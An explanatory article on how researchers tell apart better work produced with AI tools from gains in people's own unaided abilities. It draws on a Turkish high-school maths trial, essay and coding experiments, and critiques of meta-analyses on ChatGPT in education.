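# Measuring whether AI assistance improves people's own abilities or only the work they produce

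## Doing better with AI and being able to do more without it

People usually produce better work while an AI tool is helping them. To find out whether they have also become more able themselves, researchers take the tool away and test what people can do alone. A tool can improve people's work while they use it and still leave them less able without it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reported the best-known case, a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

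The trial ran over four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic at the board, students worked through practice problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam without laptops. Each exam problem was conceptually very similar to one of the practice problems. Both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades, so they had a reason to try at both.

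Only the practice period differed between groups. Some classes practised with their textbooks and notes, as usual. Others used GPT Base, a plain chat interface to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. A third group used GPT Tutor, the same model with hidden instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers also gave GPT Tutor the correct answer to each problem and the mistakes students tend to make on it.

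During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than students who had only textbooks, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while the GPT Tutor group showed no detectable difference from it.

### Reading the 17%

These comparisons carry weight because chance, not the student or the teacher, decided who got which tool. Had students chosen for themselves, the chatbot group might have filled up with those already struggling, and their poor exam results would be weak evidence about the chatbot. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so the remaining differences reflect the effect of the tool plus luck. In this school, students were placed in ordinary classrooms at random, and the researchers then assigned whole classrooms to the three conditions. The previous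 year's grades were almost identical across the groups (0.81, 0.82 and 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1). Luck can still affect the results more than the number of students suggests, because classmates share a teacher and a room, which makes the trial more like an experiment on about fifty classrooms than on a thousand separate people.

The percentages need some care because students found the problems hard and the starting scores were low. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues' *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the working paper of the same trial, gives the scores. On a scale of 0 to 100, the textbook group averaged 28.4 in practice and 32.1 in the exam. GPT Base raised practice scores by 13.7 points and lowered exam scores by 5.4 points, which is 17% of the textbook group's exam average.

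Whether 5.4 points is a lot depends on how much students differ from one another anyway. The usual measure of that is the standard deviation. To calculate it, take each score's distance from the average, square the distances, average the squares and take the square root. For the exam it was 27.7 points. Dividing a difference between two averages by the standard deviation gives an effect size, written d:

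d = (average with the tool − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

On the exam, the effect size for GPT Base was d = −5.4 ÷ 27.7, or about −0.19. If scores followed a bell curve, the middle student in the GPT Base group would rank at about the 42nd percentile of the textbook group. In the practice sessions, the effect sizes were +0.48 for GPT Base and +1.26 for GPT Tutor. The 0.48 matches the 48% only because the average and standard deviation of the practice scores are nearly equal. Effect sizes have no units, so they can be used to roughly compare trials that used quite different tests.

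The evidence that GPT Base did some harm is stronger than the evidence that the harm was 17%. The standard errors in the working paper imply that its true effect on exam scores was a loss of between 1 and 10 points. A simpler, preregistered comparison of averages put the loss at 3.5 points, and adding students who skipped the background survey put it at 6.9. For GPT Tutor, the same calculation from the standard errors gives a range from about 3 points worse to 2 points better, which rules out a large loss but not a small one.

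The study also covered only one subject in one school, when chatbots were still a novelty, and followed students only over the short term, as Dolan (2026) notes in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*. Better designs may do more than avoid harm. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn*, Bastani describes a later trial in which students did better on a final exam when software chose the difficulty of their next problem based on their chats and attempts. The comparison group had the same tutor but a fixed order of problems, so the result favours one AI design over another but doesn't show how either compares with no AI.

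### Four outcomes that can come apart

The practice marks in this trial are an output score: the quality or quantity of work that people produce while the AI tool is available. The exam marks measure unaided capability, what a person can do on a task of the same kind with the tool removed. (Building a fair unaided test takes some work of its own.)

A third outcome is confidence, a person's own rating of how well they can do, or have done, a task. After each exam, students rated how much they had learned and how well they had performed. The GPT Base group did worse on the exam than the textbook group, but their ratings were no lower. The GPT Tutor group did no better than the textbook group, but they rated their exam performance higher. Self-ratings have known biases, and a school that relied on these ratings instead of the exam would have been misled.

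The trial did not directly measure the fourth outcome, awareness, which is how readily a person notices relevant things unprompted, such as a risk, an error or their own reliance on AI. The nearest evidence comes from the chatbot's mistakes. Students' most common message to GPT Base was some version of "What is the answer?", and when Bastani and colleagues asked it that question ten times for each problem, it was right only 51% of the time. Practice marks in the GPT Base group were lower on the problems it tended to get wrong. They dropped about as much for arithmetic errors as for errors of method, although high-school students should be able to catch the arithmetic, which suggests that they were copying. But the researchers say they cannot tell whether students lacked the awareness to notice the errors or noticed them and didn't bother to fix them, because both lead to the same wrong answer.

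The exam result is more likely due to students copying answers, and so skipping the practice, than to the chatbot teaching them wrong methods. If wrong methods had misled students, the harm should have been greatest on exam problems that matched the practice problems the chatbot most often solved by a wrong method. The researchers found no evidence of that pattern. Chatbots now seldom get school mathematics wrong. A more accurate chatbot would have raised the practice marks further in this 2023 trial, but nothing in the data suggests that it would have prevented the harm to exam results.

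An invented example shows how the four outcomes can change independently. Four junior analysts write reports with an AI assistant for twelve weeks. In the first and last weeks, their manager counts the acceptable reports each analyst finishes with the assistant, and has each write one report without it, which is marked out of 100. Each analyst predicts their own mark. The manager also secretly plants ten errors in their reading material and counts how many each analyst points out.

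| Analyst | Output score (reports a week) | Unaided capability (mark) | Confidence (predicted mark) | Awareness (errors raised, of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 → 7 | 60 → 50 | 60 → 75 | 6 → 3 |
| Ben | 4 → 6 | 60 → 52 | 65 → 50 | 4 → 7 |
| Chloe | 5 → 4 | 55 → 68 | 55 → 72 | 6 → 4 |
| Dev | 5 → 4 | 55 → 66 | 70 → 60 | 4 → 8 |

Ana lets the assistant write and signs the result. Ben does the same until a bad mistake gets through, and then he stops trusting both the assistant and himself. Chloe drafts alone and asks the assistant to explain what she doesn't understand. She finishes less work but learns a lot, and becomes confident enough to stop double-checking. Dev has the assistant criticise his drafts and discovers how much he used to miss. For any two columns, one analyst improves on the first and gets worse on the second, and another does the reverse. All four column averages go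 up, so a manager who looked only at averages would report success on all four measures, even though every analyst got worse on two of them.

### Older versions of the distinction

Education researchers distinguished output from capability long before chatbots. In *Partners in Cognition*, Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991) separated effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person is working with it, from effects *of* a technology, which remain in the person afterwards and which they called a cognitive residue. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* gives the example of playing the piano with a metronome. Playing more rhythmically while the metronome ticks is an effect with the technology, and having a better sense of rhythm afterwards is an effect of it. Salomon and his co-authors did not expect the residue to form by itself, because they argued that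 both kinds of effect depend on how mindfully the person engages in the partnership. This fits the contrast between copying an answer and working from a hint.

Psychologists who study memory and skill arrived at a related distinction without any machine in the picture. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define learning as the relatively permanent change that supports later recall and use in new situations. Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or immediately after it. Their review collects experiments in which the two part company:

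- Students learned to find the volumes of four kinds of solid. Those who practised one kind at a time solved more problems during practice than those who met the kinds in mixed order. A week later the mixed group did better.
- Children threw beanbags at a target, some always from 3 feet and others from 2 and 4 feet. On a later test from 3 feet the second group was more accurate, though it had never practised at that distance.
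- Rats wandered a maze for ten days without a reward and seemed to learn little. Once food appeared at the end, their errors fell almost at once to the level of rats that had found food there all along.

So people can score well in practice while learning little, and they can also learn without visibly improving. Making practice easier can produce high scores with little learning, and an AI tool that supplies answers makes practice very easy.

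The two distinctions overlap, but the Turkish trial shows how they differ. Students took the exam without the tool, so it measured an effect of the technology and not just an effect with it. But they took it in the same session as the practice, so by Soderstrom and Bjork's definition it was still largely a measure of performance. The exam can't show whether the 17% deficit would have faded or grown by the following month.

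### Y, K0 and K1

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, proposes a notation that separates what people produce with AI from what they can do without it. Y is the output a person produces with the tool, such as an essay, code or a solved problem. K0 is the person's unaided capability before a period of using the tool, and K1 is their unaided capability afterwards. Fan includes performance after a delay and on new problems in both K0 and K1. The change in capability is K1 − K0.

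In these terms the practice marks are Y and the exam marks are K1, at least for the short run. The trial had no test of K0, only last year's grades. Random assignment partly makes up for this, because if K0 is the same on average in every group, a gap in K1 equals the gap in K1 − K0. But the trial did not measure how much each group changed. If every group would have scored 20 on such an exam before the session, the textbook group gained 12.1 points and the GPT Base group gained 6.7, so both learned. If they would have scored 30, the textbook group gained only 2.1 points and the GPT Base group lost 3.3. The published comparison is the same in both cases. "Harmed learning" therefore means that students scored lower than they would have after ordinary practice, but not necessarily lower than they would have before the session.

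Fan's main argument is about much larger datasets, the records AI companies hold of millions of conversations. One published analysis, the Anthropic Economic Index, draws on over four million. These records contain the task, the style of the exchange and the output, which is Y. They contain neither K0 nor K1, because a log of AI use covers only the occasions when the person had the AI. They also don't show whether the user is an expert saving an hour or a beginner missing a chance to learn. In an Anthropic study of 574,740 student conversations, about 47% were "direct" exchanges, in which the student gave an instruction and took the output. Some of those students may have been doing what the GPT Base group did, while others may have known the material already. More data of this kind would not distinguish between them. Neither would the finished work, since a student who delegated an assignment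 and one who learned from a long dialogue can submit much the same thing.

The exceptions are platforms that routinely test their users. Fan cites an adaptive-learning platform with 3.2 million recorded interactions. After ChatGPT's release, its students spent less time on problems that AI could easily do, and their scores rose on unsupervised work but fell on supervised retention tests. Having students' grades is not enough to isolate AI's effect. Fan reanalysed the chats and marks of 181 university students, who scored much higher on assignments, where AI was available, than in supervised exams. Fan could not attribute the gap to AI because assignments and exams also differ in format, stakes and timing.

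None of this is evidence that AI is eroding skills across the population, and Fan says so. The trials in Fan's survey that measured K1 found effects in both directions. Software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored lower on a later quiz (d = −0.74), while adults who practised empathic communication, with an AI evaluating and guiding their attempts, improved by 0.98 standard deviations. These trials are also small, with a thousand or so participants at most, and the larger datasets don't measure K1.

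### When output with the tool is what counts

A reader may reasonably ask why K1 should matter if the tool will always be available. Perkins, one of the three who separated effects with a technology from effects of it, made the fullest case for this view in *Person-plus* (1993), which argues for judging people together with their notes, instruments and colleagues rather than judging the "person-solo". A history student with a well-organised notebook on 1066 can reach the facts about as easily as one who has memorised them, so Perkins asks why it should matter whether the facts are in the student's head or in the notebook. An engineer designing a bridge uses strength tables, drawings and design software, and nobody thinks less of the bridge. Perkins complains that schools let students study with every resource and then examine them with almost none, which resembles little that they will do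 afterwards.

The argument holds for a lot of paid work. If the tool is reliable, always at hand and part of the job, an employer is right to measure Y. But the argument also implies that people have to learn to work well with the tool, so Y won't necessarily improve just because they have it. Perkins uses the term "fingertip effect" for the belief that people will exploit a tool well once it is within reach, and he thinks the belief is false. Students with word processors, for instance, mostly fixed spelling and hardly ever restructured their text.

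Perkins grants that "the case cannot be pressed too far", and K1 matters in at least three situations even to someone who cares only about results.

People may need to work without AI during an outage. Bastani and colleagues point to aviation, where the US regulator urged pilots to limit their use of autopilot so that they could still fly safely when it failed. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents whose AI assistant suggested replies during live chats and raised the number of issues they resolved per hour by 15%. When the assistant went down, agents who had worked with it kept part of that gain. Some of the rise in their output (Y) had apparently become a rise in their own ability (K1), although an outage measures ability less precisely than an exam does.

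People also need unaided capability to check the AI's work, because someone who cannot do a task will struggle to tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one. But that capability may not be enough. In an experiment with 758 knowledge workers that Tsipursky also describes, those with AI did better on 18 consulting tasks within its abilities. On one problem that the researchers had chosen because it was beyond the AI's abilities, they were 19% less likely to reach the correct answer than colleagues working alone. Nothing suggests that these people had lost any skill. They had the capability but did not use it, which is a reason to measure awareness separately.

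The last is learning the next skill. A student who never learns to find the slope of a line will lack that skill in calculus, where the gap does more harm than it did in the algebra exam. Fan makes the general point that skill formation compounds, so a test at the end of a single course understates what is at stake. Perkins similarly accepts that a teacher, a textbook or a computer can make decisions for a learner, provided the learner eventually gets the chance to develop whatever decision-making the work requires. An analyst twenty years into the job may already have had that chance, but for a fifteen-year-old practising algebra, developing that ability is the whole purpose of the exercise, and a teacher cannot tell from practice marks alone whether it is happening.

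## Why better work is weak evidence of a better worker

A finished essay or program gets one mark, but at least three things go into it: what the person can do, what the tool can do, and how much of the job the person leaves to the tool. A simplified formula shows how they mix. Let K be the person's unaided capability, T the mark the tool's work would earn by itself, and s the share of the job left to the tool. The output score Y is then roughly

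Y = (1 − s) × K + s × T

Suppose a worker's own ability (K) is 50, the AI tool's ability (T) is 80, and the tool's share of the job (s) is half, so the quality of the finished work (Y) is 65. Over the next few months the worker gets lazy. K falls to 40, s rises to three-quarters, and Y rises to 70. A colleague who began with the same numbers practises hard, raises K to 60 and leaves only a quarter of the job to the tool, so Y stays at 65. Their manager, who sees only the finished work, will conclude that the first worker improved and the second did not. Y would also rise to 70 if neither worker changed and a better model raised T to 90.

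A weighted average simplifies real collaboration, because a person and a tool together can do better or worse than either would alone. But a more realistic formula would have more unknowns, and the manager would still have only one mark from which to estimate them.

One could try to work backwards, by running the tool alone to find T, estimating s from usage records and solving for K:

K = (Y − s × T) ÷ (1 − s)

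Dividing by 1 − s magnifies marking errors. When a person leaves three-quarters of the job to the tool, a marking error of 2 points becomes an error of 8 points in K. When a person leaves all of it to the tool, Y doesn't depend on K, so K can't be calculated from Y. The method therefore works worst for the heaviest users, whose own abilities are most in doubt.

Graders are in a weaker position still, because they usually have only the text, which can look the same whether a student wrote it or pasted it. Software that detects AI-written text doesn't solve this, because it makes mistakes in both directions. If 20 students in a class of 100 paste their essays, and a detector catches 80% of pasted essays and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, it will flag 16 pasted essays and 4 honest ones, and miss the other 4 pasted essays. Even a perfect detector would only establish where the wording came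 from. It would flag a student who works out an argument and has a chatbot phrase it, and pass a student who takes the argument from the chatbot and phrases it alone, though the second student may well be less capable.

### Better essays, same test scores

*Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that measured both the work people produced and some of what they took away from it. (Yizhou Fan, who led it, is not the Fan who proposed the Y, K0 and K1 notation.) In the summer of 2023, 117 university students, none of them native English speakers, spent two hours reading source material and drafting a 200- to 400-word essay in English about education in 2035, then had an hour to revise it.

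The researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups for the revision. The first could chat with GPT-4, which had the reading material, the marking scheme and the student's draft. The researchers had set it up to give advice, not to write the essay. The second group chatted live with an experienced teacher of academic writing. The third used checklist software that commented on grammar, style, originality and structure, and the fourth had no extra help.

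Researchers marked each draft and each revision out of 25. The students also took a ten-question multiple-choice test about AI in education before and after the task. Afterwards they answered ten more questions about AI in healthcare to test transfer, or whether they could apply what they had learned to a new subject.

| Support during revision | Students | First draft (of 25) | Gain from revising | Gain on knowledge test (points of 100) | Transfer test (of 100) |
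|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35 | 13.5 | +3.6 | +19.3 | 78.2 |
| Writing teacher | 25 | 14.9 | +1.5 | +13.7 | 77.1 |
| Checklist software | 30 | 14.4 | +1.4 | +16.1 | 77.7 |
| No extra help | 27 | 14.7 | +1.6 | +20.0 | 78.5 |

The ChatGPT group's essays improved by about 2 points more than those of any other group, including the one with the teacher. Compared with the group that had no extra help, the effect size was about 0.66, measured against the spread of first-draft scores. This lead slightly overstates the benefit, because the ChatGPT group started 1.1 points below the group without help and finished only 0.8 above it. The difference in first drafts was small enough to be due to chance, but low first scores tend to rise somewhat anyway, because they partly reflect bad luck.

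The knowledge and transfer tests showed no detectable difference between the groups, but this doesn't establish that they learned the same amount. Given the spread of the scores, the ChatGPT group's true gain in knowledge could have been anywhere from about 8 points smaller to 7 points larger than that of the group without help. Since the average gain across all students was 18 points, the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect in either direction.

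The two kinds of measure also cover different abilities, since the essays were marked for writing and the tests asked what students knew about AI. Nobody wrote another essay without ChatGPT, so the experiment doesn't show whether the students became better writers. It does show that an essay can improve by 2 points without any visible change in what its author knows about the subject. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (Yan, Greiff and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that comes closer to testing whether people improve. Undergraduates gave better feedback on each other's work while an AI assistant helped them, but much of the improvement faded when the researchers took the assistant away.

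Copying may explain part of the improvement in the essays. Fan and colleagues noticed some students pasting ChatGPT's example sentences into their essays to satisfy the marking scheme, despite the limits on the chatbot. The computer logs fit this. Students with ChatGPT moved back and forth between the chat window and their text, while students without help more often went back to the reading material and the instructions. The researchers call this pattern "metacognitive laziness", meaning that students leave the AI to check and steer their progress. They admit that they had no established measure of it, so the name is more of a hypothesis than a finding. Still, logs like these are better evidence of who did what than anything a grader can infer from the finished essay.

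### What grading can and cannot fix

The first safeguard when comparing essays is blind grading, in which graders don't know who wrote a piece, which group the writer was in, or whether it was written before or after the help. Otherwise, graders may mark revisions up because they expect them to be better, or mark AI prose down because they dislike it. Researchers can prevent most of this by removing names and dates, shuffling the pieces and using graders from outside the project. Fan and colleagues marked the essays within the team and do not mention blinding. Blinding has become harder because graders who recognise a chatbot's style can often guess which group the writer was in.

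The second safeguard is to have two people grade the same work and see whether they agree. A common measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between the essays, as opposed to differences between graders, and 1 means perfect agreement. In the essay experiment two researchers marked 12 essays independently, with ICCs above 0.85, and one researcher then marked all the rest. Twelve is few, given 234 drafts and revisions. If an ICC of 0.85 held for the total mark, the typical error in one mark would be

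error = standard deviation × √(1 − ICC) = 2.97 × √0.15 ≈ 1.15 points

The gain from draft to revision depends on two marks, so its typical error would be about 1.6 points. That is nearly as large as the difference between the groups, which makes any single student's gain hard to interpret. Averaged over 35 students, the error shrinks to about 0.3 points. But errors that favour one group don't shrink as more students are added, so blinding matters more than a high ICC in a comparison like this one. Even if two blind graders agree perfectly about an essay, they may both be wrong about the student's ability.

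What counts as better work depends on the marking scheme. Here 15 of the 25 points were for content, 4 for academic style, and 2 each for length, basic correctness and originality. The originality points were for not copying sentences from the reading material. Graders could check for that, but not for sentences copied from a private chat with ChatGPT. The chatbot also had access to the scheme, and the researchers suspect that clear criteria are a large part of why it helped so much.

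Counting output instead of judging it brings a different problem, because AI makes it easy to produce more. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, pooled 23 studies of AI coding assistants and avoided lines of code as a measure whenever a study reported another. An assistant can add comments and redundant code that raise the count without making the program do more. They preferred commits, the separate batches of changes that programmers save to a project, though programmers can inflate those too. Lists can also be padded. Suppose someone names 6 risks in a plan, 5 of them real, and with an AI tool names 20, of which 10 are real. The number of real risks has doubled, but the share that are real has fallen from 83% to 50%. Researchers can defend using either the number or the share if they choose it before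 seeing the results, and ideally they report both.

Testing students without AI doesn't always show whether their own abilities have improved. A student who has spent a term with a chatbot may come to write like one, with tidy paragraphs that each open with a linking phrase. In a supervised exam without AI, a marking scheme that gives 4 points for structure, flow and linking words could reward those habits. This is a real gain if the course teaches academic style, but if the grader takes fluent structure as a sign of clear thinking, the mark overstates what the student can do. Separate marks for style and content make the difference visible. It also helps to set a new topic, where remembered sentences are of little use, and to ask the student to explain or defend a claim aloud.

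### The same confusion in pooled reviews

Several meta-analyses have combined dozens of small studies of ChatGPT in education, averaging their effect sizes and giving more weight to the more precise studies. Most report g, which is d with a correction for small samples. Two drew particular attention. *Does ChatGPT Enhance Student Learning?* (Deng and colleagues, 2025) pooled 62 studies and reported an effect of 0.70 on academic performance. Wang and Fan (2025) pooled 51 studies and reported effects of 0.87 on learning performance and 0.46 each on students' perceptions of learning and higher-order thinking. Taken at face value, either the 0.70 or the 0.87 would make a general-purpose chatbot more effective than tutoring software designed to teach.

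Yan and colleagues objected that the 0.70 "probably reflects immediate task success rather than learning". Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) went through the underlying studies one at a time in *Color Me Confounded*, which makes it possible to check this objection. Deng's 62 studies contained 63 comparisons between a ChatGPT group and a group without it. Of these, 14 measured only outcomes such as motivation or students' own ratings of their learning, and one was unclear. The other 48 tested students' knowledge or work directly, but in 7 of them the ChatGPT group could still use ChatGPT during the final test. In a translation study, for example, one group translated the test passage with ChatGPT and the other did it by hand. Lawson and colleagues accepted the remaining 41 comparisons as direct measures of learning. They also accepted 28 of the 46 comparisons analysed in Wang and Fan's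 review; in 8 of the others, students used ChatGPT during the test. Many studies appear in both reviews.

These counts only partly support the complaint. If all 48 direct comparisons counted equally towards the 0.70, and ChatGPT had no effect in the 41 where students took the test without it, the other 7 would need an average effect of 4.8, which is implausibly large. So having the tool in the exam probably inflated the figure but didn't produce most of it. In those 41 comparisons, the ChatGPT group did significantly better in 27 and significantly worse in only 2.

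The bigger weakness is that the groups may have differed in more than their use of ChatGPT. Lawson and colleagues checked whether both groups had the same kind of teaching, the same practice for the test and the same time to learn. Of the 27 comparisons that favoured ChatGPT, 1 clearly met all three conditions, 11 failed at least one, and 15 gave too little information to judge. If students with ChatGPT get feedback and the others get none, a better result may be due to the feedback. Weidlich, Gasevic and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in Education*, had already criticised Deng's review on similar grounds. They argue that an effect cannot be interpreted unless researchers describe exactly what the ChatGPT group did, describe what the comparison group did, and use a valid measure of learning. Only a small minority of the studies they audited met all three requirements. They add that the pooled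 figures could be too low or too high.

Deng and colleagues had conceded some of this in their review, including weak baseline controls and simplistic measures of learning. They also called their outcome "academic performance", but Lawson and colleagues don't accept that as a defence against the charge of confusing performance with learning, because the review's title asks about learning.

Programming offers a cleaner comparison because Maier and colleagues separated the studies by what students could use in the exam. In the three studies where the AI group could use AI in the exam, its advantage was 0.76. In the seven where it could not, the effect was −0.06, with a range of uncertainty from −0.36 to 0.24. The average over all the studies, 0.14, describes neither situation. The evidence is only suggestive, because there are few studies and the two sets differ in other ways, but it is what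 one would expect if the extra marks came from using AI during the exam.

Publication bias is another reason to distrust the averages. Studies with striking results are more likely to be published, which raises the average. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, by Bartoš and co-authors, gathered 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses. After adjustment for this bias, the average effect fell to 0.196, about a third of its original size, with a range of uncertainty from 0.000 to 0.323. The paper also estimated that the effect in a new study might fall anywhere from −1.5 to 1.9, so a teacher can learn very little from the average about what will happen in one classroom. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* separately re-analyzed Wang and Fan's studies and found no evidence of an effect after adjusting for the bias.

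Reviews disagree about the size of the effect and about publication bias. *LLAMA LIMA*, a review of generative AI in mathematics learning that is updated every two months, put the effect at 0.57 in its fifth version, from 34 studies, and found no evidence of publication bias. Fan, in the paper on skill formation, cites a lower estimate of 0.42 from a living review in the same field, along with a warning of substantial publication bias. Some disagreement is to be expected, because adjustments for unpublished studies depend on assumptions about which results are missing. The critics have shown that the large averages are poor evidence that AI helps people learn, but they haven't shown that it doesn't help.

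On 22 April 2026 the journal *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications* retracted one of the two reviews, Wang and Fan's *The Effect of ChatGPT on Students' Learning Performance, Learning Perception, and Higher-Order Thinking*. Other researchers had by then cited it hundreds of times, according to Code Acts in Education's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*. The editor says in the *Retraction Note* that "discrepancies in the meta-analysis", first raised by Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic, undermined confidence in the analysis and its conclusions. Wang and Fan did not respond to the journal's correspondence about the retraction.

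The editor did not list the discrepancies or rule on whether the review had confused better work with learning. Lawson and colleagues found some odd entries among its 51 studies: one article counted twice, one that was itself a meta-analysis, one with no comparison between an experimental and a control group, and two in which students never used ChatGPT themselves. It is unknown whether these were among the editor's reasons. The retraction removes one number from the debate, but most of the studies behind it remain in the literature, and many are also in Deng's review.

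### What an output score is good for

An output score is sound evidence of how well a person and a tool work together. We can fairly conclude from the essay experiment that an hour of revising with GPT-4, when it has the marking scheme, improves a short essay more than an hour of revising alone. A university could use output scores in the same way to choose between two writing assistants. A firm could use them to test whether a training course helps its staff use their current assistant, provided everyone uses the same version before and after. A change in scores could then reflect a real skill, even if staff can exercise it only with the assistant.

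Gains in output also may not carry over from one setting to another. In the coding studies that Maier and colleagues pooled, AI raised productivity by 0.73 standard deviations in laboratory experiments. The estimate was 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and neither differed reliably from zero. Laboratory tasks are short and self-contained, while working programmers spend much of their time on old code, reviews and coordination. An employer who expects the laboratory gain in output from existing staff on existing projects may well be disappointed.

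## Testing the person with the tool removed

The score on an unaided test depends on what people have to do, how soon they do it, how new the problems are, what they stand to gain from a good answer and whether they really work alone. Four randomised experiments from 2025 and 2026 differed on these points. In two of them, people who had worked with AI did worse on the unaided test than people who had not, and in the other two they did better.

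### What people have to do

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 software developers who regularly used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, working from brief explanations and examples. A random half also had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that would write all the code if asked. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI.

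Developers given the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (d = −0.74). Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. With only 26 people in each group, the true gap could be from about 1 to 7 points.

In the quiz, developers had to find faults in code, work out what code does and show that they understood the ideas behind the Trio library. They didn't have to write any code, because Shen and Tamkin did not want to penalise syntax errors that anyone can fix with a quick search. The result therefore reflects how well developers understood Trio more than how well they could write a program with it. The gap was widest on fault-finding and narrowest on code reading, so a quiz on code reading alone would have shown less harm. Developers without AI had run into more errors during the task and had to fix them alone, which is good practice for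 finding faults, while both groups had read plenty of code.

Asking for an explanation is a quick way to find out whether people understood the work they handed in. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants wrote an email about a problem at work, some of them with AI. Then, without AI, they had to explain the root cause to an imaginary boss who hadn't read the email. Someone who had sent the AI's analysis without understanding it would struggle. But some people do a job well and explain it badly, so asking for an explanation can't replace testing them on the task itself.

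A test of how well people check AI output or news claims has to include both correct and faulty material. Suppose someone reads 50 true claims and 50 false ones, accepts 40 of the true ones and rejects 30 of the false ones. A few months later they accept only 25 true claims but reject 45 false ones. A test with only the false claims would show a large improvement, but they were right 70 times out of 100 both times and have only become more suspicious. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, suggests subtracting the average credibility people give to false claims from the average they give to true ones, which cancels out general suspicion. Researchers also have to decide whether to allow a web search, because checking a claim online and judging it from memory are different abilities, even though neither involves AI.

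Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, gave 2,238 adults a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making key information easy to find. Some then practised by rewriting a poor cover letter with an AI tool that applied the principles for them, some rewrote it alone, and some did not practise. Everyone then had seven minutes to rewrite a different letter without AI. Those who had practised with the tool did better than those who had practised alone (d = 0.38).

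For that comparison, GPT-4o marked the letters on the five principles that the lesson had taught and the tool had applied. This fairly tests whether people learned the lesson, but it is a generous measure of writing skill. Lira and colleagues also asked other people to choose which of two letters was more likely to earn an interview. The AI group's letters scored 0.54, against 0.50 for people who had practised alone. In a further experiment, GPT-4o gave higher marks to people who had practised with AI than to people who had received feedback from professional editors (d = 0.20), but human readers rated the two groups' chances of an interview the same.

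### How soon the test comes and how new the problems are

Lira and colleagues invited their participants back the next day to see whether the advantage of practising with AI would last. Among the 87% who returned, the advantage was about the same size (d = 0.41).

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested students immediately after they studied a topic and again a week later. The 211 students, at Middlebury College in the United States, spent up to 35 minutes learning about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and writing an essay on it. A random half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, and the rest had only ordinary sources such as Google and Wikipedia. On the immediate test, taken without AI, the comparison group averaged 56.3% and the AI group scored 6.7 percentage points higher. A week later, the comparison group averaged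 49.5% and the AI group scored 5.1 points higher.

Both gaps equal 0.27 standard deviations. The first test had five questions and the second had ten, and percentage scores vary less on a longer test because luck matters less. The first gap could be anywhere from under 1 point to 13, and the second from under 1 to nearly 10, so the trial can't show whether any of the advantage faded.

In the second session, students also wrote an essay without AI, on a new question about the same topic. Those who had been free to use AI the week before scored higher than the comparison group on style (by 0.30 standard deviations) and relevance (by 0.26). Their first essays, written with AI available, had been only slightly better than the comparison group's, and that difference could have been due to chance. In this study, scoring only the first essays would have mostly missed the gain that appeared when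 students wrote without AI.

Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, tested students after the longest delay and found that those allowed to use ChatGPT scored lower. He gave 120 business students at a Brazilian university two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in artificial intelligence. He randomly chose half to be allowed ChatGPT and told the other half not to use AI. Forty-five days later, 85 of the students took a surprise multiple-choice test. The ChatGPT group averaged 57.5% and the group without AI averaged 68.5% (d = −0.68).

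Without a test on the first day, nobody can tell whether the ChatGPT group learned less or forgot faster. Barcaui draws a forgetting curve for each group, but both curves start from an assumed score of 100%, and only their end points were measured. He also assigned each student one topic but tested everyone on the whole set, so it is unclear how much of the test covered material a given student had prepared. Students also drop out over long delays. The two groups lost almost the same number (17 and 18), but not necessarily the same kinds of student.

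A test that repeats a practice problem lets people pass by remembering the answer, however long the delay. Repeating a pre-test also introduces practice effects, which are a separate problem. Trattner grades new problems by how much they differ from the practice problems. If someone practised on health claims that a published trial could settle, another such claim would be near transfer. A health claim that turns on a doctored photograph would be further away, and a political claim that needs the same checking strategy would be further still. In the study by Lira and colleagues, people practised on one cover letter and then rewrote another, which tested near transfer and doesn't show that anyone would write a better report.

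### Warnings, payment and hidden AI use

People who know before they practice that they will be tested without AI may rely on it less, and people warned before a delayed test can revise for it. Contractor and Reyes told students to expect tests in the first session but not in the second, and only 5% said they had looked anything up in between. A surprise test suits an employer worried about sudden outages, while an announced test is more informative for a school whose students know that exams are coming.

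Payment affects both how people practise and how hard they try on the test afterwards. Shen and Tamkin paid every developer $150 whatever the score and told them to finish the programs as fast as they could. This gave the developers good reason to let the assistant do the work. Contractor and Reyes gave students a lottery ticket for each correct answer, with 30 prizes of $100, and told them before they started learning that their performance would affect what they earned.

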